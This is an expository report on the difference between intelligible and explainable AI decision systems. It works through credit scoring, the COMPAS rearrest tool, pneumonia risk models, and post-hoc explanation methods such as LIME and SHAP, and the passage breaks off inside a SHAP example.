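# Intelligibility and explainability in AI decisions: the philosophical difference and its ethical and legal consequences

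## Opaque decisions and where the opacity comes from

Banks, courts and hospitals use computer systems to score how likely a borrower is to repay, a defendant is to be arrested again, or a patient is to die of pneumonia. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists want such systems to be intelligible and explainable. A system is intelligible when a person can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. It is explainable when someone can give an account of the output afterwards, even if nobody can follow the system itself. The two properties differ because such an account can be clear and convincing yet misdescribe what the system did. This difference affects whether anyone can justify the decision to the person it concerns, who answers for it, and what a court can review.

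A person applies for a loan and is refused. The letter cites length of employment and income insufficient for the amount of credit requested. Both phrases come from a sample form, published by US regulators, that lists twenty-four ready-made reasons. Most lenders pick from this list because proper use of the form protects them legally, according to *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018). Two quite different lenders could have sent this letter.

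The first lender adds up points from a short table. The figures below are invented, but the method is old and common in credit scoring.

| Item | Applicant's answer | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 14 months | 10 | 25 |
| Loan payment as a share of income | 31% | 12 | 30 |
| Late payments in the last two years | none | 25 | 25 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 3 years | 9 | 20 |
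| Total | | 56 | 100 |

The pass mark is 60, so the applicant falls four points short. The two reasons in the letter are the two rows where the applicant lost the most points. Anyone with the table can check this and work out things the letter leaves out. For instance, if two years in a job earn 16 points instead of 10, ten more months in the job would have brought the total to 62.

The second lender feeds several hundred items about the applicant into a large model fitted to past loans. The model returns 0.81, and the lender refuses everyone below 0.85. Nobody at the lender can trace how the model got from those items to 0.81. To fill in the letter, the lender runs a separate tool that changes one item at a time, keeping the others fixed, and records how far the number moves. Length of employment and income move it most, so the lender gives the same two reasons in the letter.

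The first lender's reasons are part of the calculation that led to the refusal, while the second lender's come from a separate calculation it ran afterwards. These later reasons may well be right, but neither the applicant nor the lender has a table to check them against. They are also a poor guide to the next case. Selbst and Barocas warn that people take the reasons for one decision as a general rule, when a complex model's output for a similar-looking applicant may rest on quite different grounds.

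Even the first lender's letter is a poor substitute for the table. Selbst and Barocas retell a hypothetical from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, in which an applicant falls one point short on a table of eight items. A better answer on any item would have changed the result, so all eight are equally good reasons for the denial, and a lender that lists four of them in a letter has chosen arbitrarily. An applicant who saw the table would understand this immediately.

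A lender could also write only that the computer returned a refusal. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, accept that as a reason but not as an explanation. They compare it to telling a child who wants a second piece of candy, "Because I said so."

### Scores, thresholds and training

Both lenders use what engineers call a decision function. Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the applicant's details, f(x) for the score, and t for the threshold. The lender grants the loan if f(x) ≥ t and refuses it otherwise. For the first lender n is 4, and

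f(x) = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + p₃(x₃) + p₄(x₄),

where each p looks up the points in one row of the table. The second lender's f has no such short form, because the effect of each input depends on the values of many others. In both cases people choose t. A lender that raises it makes fewer bad loans and turns away more borrowers who would have repaid.

The function f usually comes from training. The lender collects past loans, each with the borrower's details x and an outcome y, say 1 for repaid and 0 for not. A learning algorithm starts with a function containing adjustable numbers and repeatedly changes them to shrink the total gap between f(x) and y across all the past loans. Nobody writes the rule down in advance. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that this procedure is designed only to reduce error, which correlation alone can achieve. The finished function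 may therefore contain any pattern that helped on the past loans, whether or not it reflects what makes people repay.

Training alone does not make a system opaque. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, has trained its models with logistic regression, which weights each input, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Lipton reports that FICO gave interpretability as a reason for this choice. The type of model is also an unreliable sign of opacity. Lipton argues that a weighted sum with enough inputs, or a decision tree with enough branches, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

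### Burrell's three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell asked why people who receive an algorithm's decision rarely have any concrete sense of how the algorithm reached it. She distinguished three sources of this opacity, each of which calls for a different remedy.

One source of opacity is secrecy, where an organisation knows how its system works but does not disclose it. Selbst and Barocas, who build on Burrell, add that people may not even know that a system is scoring them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. The COMPAS score does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Disclosure to the public, or to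 an auditor who keeps the details confidential, would remove this kind of ignorance, but firms have strategic motives to resist it and trade-secret law sometimes helps them. Secrecy is not specific to computers, since a bank manager can also withhold the reasons for a refusal.

Burrell's next source of opacity is a lack of technical skill. Source code is of little use to a loan applicant who cannot read it, so disclosure alone may change nothing. The remedy is education or, more realistically for most applicants, an expert who reads the material for them. This kind of opacity exists for some people and not for others, a feature that the philosophical paper *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes as perspectival.

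The same paper also borrows the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how a particular run went, including the data that went in. A programmer can know the first two without knowing the third, which is often the one that matters to a person whose application was refused. COMPAS, for example, needs more than 130 entries. Rudin calculates that if the people who type them in get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

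The third source is a mismatch between how learned models work and how people reason. Training finds whatever combination of hundreds of inputs lowers the error, and that combination need not correspond to any step a person would take or could put into words. The mismatch remains even when the system is public and the reader is an expert. To address it, the builder can choose a function that people can follow, or someone can produce a simplified account of one that they cannot.

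*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity that experts can face, that of the finished function and that of the learning process that produced it. An engineer may have full access to a neural network's learning mechanism and still be unable to see why it arrived at this function and not another. Learning is better understood in linear models, where, as Lipton notes, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

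*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers another division, separating "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing. These roughly match Burrell's secrecy and mismatch. A third, "deep" kind concerns the information that the data contain and how new methods or additional data might change it, which seems to matter more for privacy than for a loan refusal. Burrell's division is more useful here because it shows what a given remedy can achieve. If the first lender keeps its points table secret, the table is opaque too, but a duty to disclose it would remove that opacity completely. The same duty would barely help the second lender's applicants, and probably its own staff, understand its decisions.

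### Rules too complex to follow and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas accept Burrell's third source but find two problems in it that critics often conflate. One is inscrutability, which occurs when a model's rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". They tie inscrutability to four mathematical properties. People find a model easier to follow if it is linear (each extra year in a job adds the same amount to the score), monotonic (extra years never push the score first up and then down) and continuous (the score has no sudden jumps), and if it has few inputs, since nobody can picture a relationship in more than three dimensions.

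The other problem is that a rule can be readable and still make no sense to the reader. Taylor described a real scoring system from around 1980 that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to a year and five months, and 27 points for a year and a half to three years and five months. Applicants did not get 39 points again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas cite the system as a complex one, and as a whole it may well have been, but anyone can easily read the part about addresses. The reader still has no idea why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who has been settled for three years. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive, meaning not just that they are surprising but that intuition gives no guidance about them at all.

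A medical case shows how this differs from an ordinary mistake. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk of death from pneumonia. Doctors could see that this was wrong because asthma patients had done better only after going to hospital earlier and receiving more intensive care. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had attached significance to skin cancer instead. A doctor could read that rule just as easily but would not know whether to delete it or keep it.

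People can easily invent a plausible story to explain a correlation, whether or not the story is true. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs, and an executive at the company involved suggested, perhaps correctly, that such people make active choices. Selbst and Barocas both remembered a well-known image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, but they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that the reverse story would have convinced them equally well.

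When a model is inscrutable, people need a usable description of its rules. If a rule is nonintuitive, they already have the description but need to know why the rule is what it is. Selbst and Barocas would look for that explanation in records of how the developers built the model. They think restricting models to causal relationships would not solve this problem, because real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange as correlations. Inscrutability has to be addressed first, because nobody can judge whether a rule is sensible before being able to read it.

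### An unsettled vocabulary

Writers use the same terms in incompatible ways. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, Miller (2018) equates interpretability with explainability, using both to mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining decisions and making decisions that are easier to understand in the first place are two ways to achieve this. Lipton doubts that interpretability is a single concept and divides it into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which may convey something useful without showing how it works.

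Rudin distinguishes an interpretable model, which has a form that people can use directly, from an explanation, which in computer science now means a second model that imitates a black box. The imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Rudin prefers to call these imitations "summaries of predictions". In legal scholarship, Babic and Cohen (2023) make the same distinction in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* and call explainable AI "fool's gold".

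Other writers use these terms differently. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, call both routes "intelligible". Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, complain that machine learning researchers have taken the word "explanation" from philosophy and the social sciences and use it for something else.

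Practitioners also disagree. In an interview study, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants treated explainability and interpretability as interchangeable. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, reports a survey whose 34 responses named 40 distinct methods of explanation. In *GFGE* (October 2026), Zhong still found the terminology inconsistent.

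This disagreement matters beyond specialist circles because rules and contracts use the same words. If a regulator demands "interpretable" credit decisions, the second lender's tool supplies one kind of interpretability on Lipton's usage but none on Rudin's, under which the lender should have built a different model.

From here on, this report uses the following terms in fixed senses. A system is opaque when the relevant people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, whatever the cause. It is intelligible to a given person when that person can follow how it works well enough for a given purpose. Computer scientists often call this interpretability, and a model is inherently interpretable when people can read its own structure as its explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output produced afterward, either by a separate method or by the system itself. A system is explainable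 when such accounts can be given of its outputs, which is a narrower sense than many authors use. Explicability, a term from AI ethics, refers to a principle that combines intelligibility with accountability.

A justification, as Miller defines it, shows why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it. Neither lender's letter contains one. In these terms, the second lender's model is explainable but not intelligible, and the first lender's table is intelligible to anyone the lender allows to see it.

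## Intelligibility, or being able to follow how a system works

Intelligibility, as defined above, depends on a person and a purpose as well as on the system. In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argue that intelligibility and accuracy matter only if they help somebody reach a goal. They therefore sort people by what they want from a system. Engineers want to build or improve it, users want to apply it to a task, and "affectees" have to live with its output. People can move between these groups, as when someone identified by a face recognition system later takes a job operating it.

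Affectees, users and engineers each need to know different things. Affectees can at most change the inputs, so they need to know which changes would have altered the output. Users need to know what the system is for and under what conditions it stops working well. Only engineers need to know the inner workings, because only they will alter them. Zhou and Danks infer that a company can make its system intelligible to users and affectees without giving away trade secrets. They add that even a deep neural network can be intelligible to affectees, since running test queries can reveal which inputs matter.

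That seems too generous. The lender with the opaque model ran such queries to fill in its letter, so on this view its model became intelligible to the applicant. Zhou and Danks give the example of the function x² − y², whose outputs a person can know without knowing which procedure computes them. But that person knows the whole function, whereas a few queries to a model with several hundred inputs reveal only a few of its outputs, and the applicant has to guess the rest. The applicant has a post-hoc explanation, which may well be enough for some purposes but is different from following the system.

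Zhou and Danks also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible. They mean simplifications, such as a description of a face recognition system that is inaccurate only in conditions its user never encounters. This is reasonable for that user, but it works badly for someone who wants to challenge a decision, because a false account could lead that person to dispute something that played no part in it.

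Full disclosure does not make a system intelligible either. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a fictional bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank hides nothing and shows her a diagram with about 150,000 weighted connections, the roughly 100,000 numbers that represent her, and the whole calculation as it runs. When Lucie asks what the number 13,483 in the middle of the network means, the bank replies that it means nothing by itself. The bank cannot even tell her whether her income, some old late payments or her interest in French film lowered her score.

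According to the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. Someone who pictures a gas as a swarm of molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The bank offers Lucie an exact calculation, but she cannot foresee its consequences. She could in principle work out the 550 by hand and still not know whether another late payment would lower it. De Regt's criterion, like that of Zhou and Danks, is relative to people, since what scientists can recognise depends on their skills. It needs one adjustment for credit models, because a theory of gases is supposed to be true of gases, whereas a person can follow a credit model and find that it is wrong about borrowers.

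### Lipton's tests

The strictest of Lipton's tests for a model is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton points out that human limits narrow the range to a few orders of magnitude. Researchers have no standard way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes an earlier study that recorded how far people's estimates of a linear model's output fell from the true value. The paper's own survey instead counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what a formula would return.

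Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A decision tree branch that tests whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150 meets this requirement. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads the weight as the vaccine's effect will sometimes be wrong about whether the vaccine raises or lowers the risk.

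Lipton's remaining test, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. A procedure passes if people understand how it behaves during training, as they do for linear models. This knowledge is of little use to a refused applicant but quite useful to a lender that retrains its model every month.

A model can pass one of Lipton's tests and fail another. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use these tests to classify the 16 interpretable methods they benchmark on 216 datasets. They list decision trees under simulatability, linear and additive models under decomposability, and nearest-neighbour methods under algorithmic transparency. They found no objective way to compare interpretability across such different models, so they compared accuracy and training time instead.

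None of these tests is quite the same as de Regt's. A clerk could pass the simulation test by adding up forty weights correctly, without noticing any pattern in them. A doctor who looks at a rising curve can tell that older patients score higher without adding anything up. For most important purposes in credit, justice and medicine, the doctor's ability seems more useful.

### Additive models and the pneumonia study

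A generalised additive model gives people such curves to look at. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as a patient's probability of dying. The function g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The constant b₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve fitted to the data that shows how much one input adds or subtracts at each of its values. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary logistic regression. The lender's points table in the previous section is also an additive model, with steps instead of smooth curves.

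The best-known use of such a model began with a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen one who survived. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, had found the pattern mentioned earlier, that asthma patients were less likely to die. A hospital that used this rule to send them home would have denied them the intensive care that kept them alive.

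The project team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned to send them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

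Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted an additive model. They also let it include a few terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. The procedure first fitted one curve for each input, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explained. It kept the best ten, making 56 terms in all.

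A reader can work out how each curve affects a patient's risk. The baseline is about −2.2 on the log-odds scale, or a 10% chance of death. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until age 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties, and reaches +0.35 at 86. An otherwise average patient therefore has a risk of about 8% at 40 and 14% at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds, which alone would raise an average patient's risk from 10% to about 23%.

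The asthma term again lowered the risk. A doctor can fix this by setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The curves also revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, perhaps because these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 because the data contained no values in that range. Whoever recorded the data had treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

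The study tested accuracy on this task and on a much larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

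Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to follow, yet they did not perform meaningfully better here. But the table leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, which beat logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, slightly more than the additive model's margin of 0.014.

### A rule list against COMPAS

A rule list is simpler still. It consists of if-then rules that apply in order, and the first one that fits a case decides it. Rudin sets the following list against COMPAS:

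1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, for anyone with more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. For everybody else, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS derived it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The algorithm looks for the list that minimises

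(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any completion of a partial list could reach. If that is worse than the best complete list so far, it discards the partial list along with everything that might have grown from it. When the search ends, the algorithm has proved that no better list exists for the training data among those it could build from the conditions supplied.

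In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) found rule lists approximately as accurate as COMPAS on cases held out from training. Rudin adds that the short list and COMPAS produce false alarms and miss rearrests at similar rates. They may still be wrong about different people. The short list uses only age, sex and prior offences, instead of the more than 130 entries used by COMPAS.

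The comparison is weaker evidence against complicated models than it first appears, because Rudin believes that COMPAS is secret but not complicated, and would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result therefore suggests that the courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. The rule lists also matched random forests on the same data, which is more relevant to the general dispute.

The short list is easy to criticise. It predicts arrest for a man of 20 with a clean record but not for a woman of 20 with the same record, and its prediction for the man changes on his twenty-first birthday. Many people would object to a court using sex in this way, and they can do so after reading one line. Angelino and colleagues warn against using such lists to make policy, because the lists are not causal and ignore the different harms of the two kinds of error.

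### Whether accuracy requires opacity

Intelligible models can be as accurate as other models, though many people think they must be less accurate. Zhou and Danks describe what they call the simple argument for that belief. Let M be all the models a builder could use and I the intelligible ones. Since I is part of M, the best model in I cannot be more accurate than the best in M, and since I is much smaller, its best model will usually be less accurate. Zhou and Danks object that this treats accuracy as the only goal. The argument also doesn't establish how large the loss is, and it could be zero. In addition, training on limited data doesn't reliably find the best model in M. In the pneumonia study, the random forests could fit far more complicated patterns than the additive model but still did worse.

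Rudin argues that the loss is usually negligible. Write L(f) for the error of a model f, and L* for the lowest error that any model achieves on the data. Rudin calls the set of all models that come close,

R(ε) = {f in M : L(f) ≤ L* + ε},

the Rashomon set, a name that alludes to the Kurosawa film in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. A finite dataset often cannot distinguish between many functions that fit it about equally well, so the set may be large. If it is large and its members differ enough in their predictions, it probably contains some that a simple function can approximate. In that case a model that is both simple and accurate exists, although finding it may take a lot of computation.

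The first half of this argument, that many accurate models exist for the same data, has good support, since very different algorithms often perform alike. It is less certain that any of those models is simple. Even a very large set of accurate models could contain only complicated ones, as may well be true of functions that recognise a face from pixels. Rudin presents the argument as a theory that would explain why simple models so often do well, and we cannot tell from it in advance whether an accurate simple model exists for a given task.

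Rudin also thinks that tests on fixed datasets underrate intelligible models, because people who can read a model can use it to find errors in the data. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, while reading the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which it asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. Rudin's group submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that the interpretable entries were as accurate as the others. She separately objects that explanations of opaque models must be partly false.

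### Recent evidence from tables of data

The dispute is mostly about tabular data, where each case is a row of named items such as age, income or blood pressure. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an older result that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap could still matter a great deal to a hospital.

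*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of model that used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to predict who had ever had a heart attack, and found almost no gap in accuracy. Two were tabular foundation models, large networks already trained on many tables, which need no further training on a new one. After the researchers removed two inputs that mostly reflected an existing diagnosis, every model scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440 AUC. The additive model reached 0.8430 and the best foundation model 0.8440, but the foundation model took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second. Removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, many times more than the difference between any two models.

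The same study shows both the usefulness and the limits of a model that people can edit. With one threshold for everybody, the additive model detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Deleting every term that used sex still left a gap of about four percentage points, because other inputs carried much of the same information. A more careful edit reduced the gap to about one point, but separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, even on an opaque boosted-tree model. An intelligible model was therefore not necessary to close the gap, although it made the source of the gap much easier to see.

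Even plain logistic regression scored 0.8405 on this survey, so a more complicated model could add little. Broader benchmarks are less favourable to simple models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model, one of them additive, on 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. The best results generally came from combining many tuned versions of a model, and foundation models dominated on small datasets. Foundation models have since increased their lead. *TabFM* (September 2026) reported a new one that ranked first on TabArena among foundation models with default settings. On a leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (November 2026), another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods.

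These rankings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much, so they do not show how much accuracy a hospital or bank would lose by choosing an additive model. They still make it hard to argue that all good methods perform the same on tabular data.

How much accuracy an intelligible model loses depends largely on interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. In an experiment by Koike (2026), in *BAM*, an additive model with one curve per input predicted bicycle rentals with a typical error of about 100 rentals. Adding pairs of inputs cut the error to 49.

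Koike also raises a problem for those who cite additive models as proof that intelligibility does not reduce accuracy. The most accurate additive models have jagged curves and irregular heat maps that a practitioner cannot interpret or check against what experts know. Koike therefore restricts the model to 15 smooth hills and valleys, each involving at most two inputs. On the bicycle data, this gave an error of 66, much better than the single curves but worse than the jagged pairs. The trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility can thus reappear even among models classed as interpretable. Researchers who find no accuracy gap should also check whether the intended readers can follow the most accurate interpretable model.

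Rudin has not yet found a high-stakes task that needs a fully opaque model, but allows that one might exist. The evidence from health surveys, credit and rearrest supports starting from the assumption that no such model is needed, but does not establish this as a general law. One of Rudin's policy proposals suits this evidence well, because it would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether any gain in accuracy justifies the opacity.

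### Images and text

A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, because no single pixel means anything. Rudin accepts that intelligibility has to take another form for images, and describes neural networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network actually calculates its answer by matching the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks these are based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) goes further and claims that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks.

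These networks are only partly intelligible. A viewer can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another's, and how much the match counted. The similarity score comes from many layers of ordinary neural network, so the viewer cannot tell whether it reflects the colour, the texture or the lighting. This hardly matters to a birdwatcher, but a radiologist who wants to know whether a match rests on the tumour or on the type of X-ray machine learns only where to look.

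Text is harder still. No rule list or additive model handles open-ended language nearly as well as large language models do, and attempts to build language models with readable parts are a separate line of research. The argument that a simple model is probably available is therefore best supported where the inputs already have names and meanings. Many decisions about loans, bail and hospital admission use such inputs, which helps Rudin's position. The argument would have less support if a bank began assessing applicants from their emails or voices.

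### Hard cases for the definition

A decision tree that asks twelve yes-or-no questions along every path has 4,096 endpoints. Lipton observes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the time it takes to use it. Whether this tree is intelligible depends on who is asking and whether they want to check a single decision or judge the whole policy. A refused applicant can read the twelve answers that led to the refusal and check each one. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree treats similar people alike would have to compare thousands of paths, and probably could not.

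The readmission model in the study by Caruana and colleagues has more than 4,000 terms, too many for any doctor to review. But typically fewer than a hundred matter for any one patient, and the software can sort those terms by the size of their contribution. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, and the largest contributions came from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

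A short formula can also be uninformative. Suppose a lender computes 3z₁ − 2z₂ and refuses anyone who scores below 10, where z₁ and z₂ are numbers that a neural network has extracted from the applicant's bank records. Anyone can do the sum, so the formula passes the simulation test. It fails decomposability because nobody knows what z₁ measures. It also fails de Regt's criterion, because without knowing that, the applicant cannot tell how a missed payment would affect the score. The model's actual input is the bank records, and nobody can follow how the network derives z₁ from them, even though the lender might call the model interpretable.

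Some systems fall between this formula and a model with named inputs. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that makes its final prediction from learned features that people can label with descriptions. The network beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and came slightly below boosted trees on several. How intelligible it is depends on whether the descriptions are correct, which a reader cannot tell from the final formula.

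A difficulty remains when people can follow a rule perfectly but cannot make sense of it. The age curve in the pneumonia model has a small jump at 67 and another at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump reflects retirement, which may change people's activity, insurance and readiness to see a doctor. They are less sure about the jump at 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an accident of the data, which are sparser at that age.

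The model is still intelligible, because a doctor knows exactly what it does at age 86 and can calculate the effect on any patient. To judge whether the rule is a good one, the doctor needs to know more about patients and hospitals, which further detail about the model would not provide. Caruana and colleagues propose refitting the model on other samples to see whether the jump persists. They assume that opaque models trained on the same data contain similar jumps, which nobody notices or investigates.

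## Explanation after the fact and whether it is true of the system

A hospital with an additive model can see the jump at age 86 and ask about it, but a lender with an opaque model has no curve to look at. The lender in the opening example changed one item at a time, a method that can give wrong answers in ordinary cases. Suppose a model deducts points from anyone who has either a recent late payment or a very new credit account, and an applicant has both. Correcting either one alone leaves the deduction in place, so the lender would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

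Most of the debate about post-hoc explanation concerns LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three can work by feeding inputs to a model and recording its scores, so nobody has to follow how the model computes them. Each method makes a different claim about the model. A lender can apply any of them correctly and still mislead the person who reads the result.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

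Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A complicated function may look simple near a single point, much as a short stretch of a winding road looks straight. LIME therefore fits a simple model, called a "local surrogate", to the opaque model's scores for inputs close to the case being explained.

1. Describe the case as a set of pieces that a person can recognise, each present or absent. In a document the pieces are words, and in a picture they are patches of similar pixels. The opaque model may use quite different inputs.
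2. Create many variants of the case by removing random selections of pieces.
3. Run the opaque model f on each variant z and record the score f(z).
4. Give each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Among linear models g that use at most K pieces, look for the one with the smallest weighted error, Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

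The explanation consists of the K pieces and their weights in g. Producing it for a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variants, took under three seconds on a laptop.

LIME has been useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have trusted the classifier.

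In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. A list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the model responds to the colour of the whole picture. And if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate will fit it. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the variants and reporting it to the user.

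The choice of σ is harder to deal with, because it decides what counts as close. Suppose a credit score stays flat up to an income of £40,000 and then climbs. For an applicant on £35,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives income no weight and a wide one gives it substantial weight. Each surrogate fits the model at its own scale, but the narrow one would give an applicant who expects a large pay rise no reason to think it would improve their score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a three-way trade-off between how closely a local model fits, how easy it is to understand and how large an area it covers. It also reports that such models could give widely varying estimates of an input's importance even when there was only one input.

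LIME's explanations also depend on chance, since step 2 picks the variants at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this because it gives distant variants little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a later study of LIME, treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An applicant who receives one list of reasons cannot know whether a second run would have produced the same list.

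### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

LIME produces a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME's weights and penalties are rules of thumb, and looked for an attribution that follows from stated principles. They found it in game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earn more together than apart. Their method, SHAP, treats inputs as players and the score as the payoff. The share of input i is

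φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and v(S) is the score to expect when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is what input i adds once S is in place. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average amount that input i adds, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

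An invented example illustrates the calculation. A model looks at whether applicants have a regular income and whether they have savings.

| What the applicant has | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Income only | 0.2 |
| Savings only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 |

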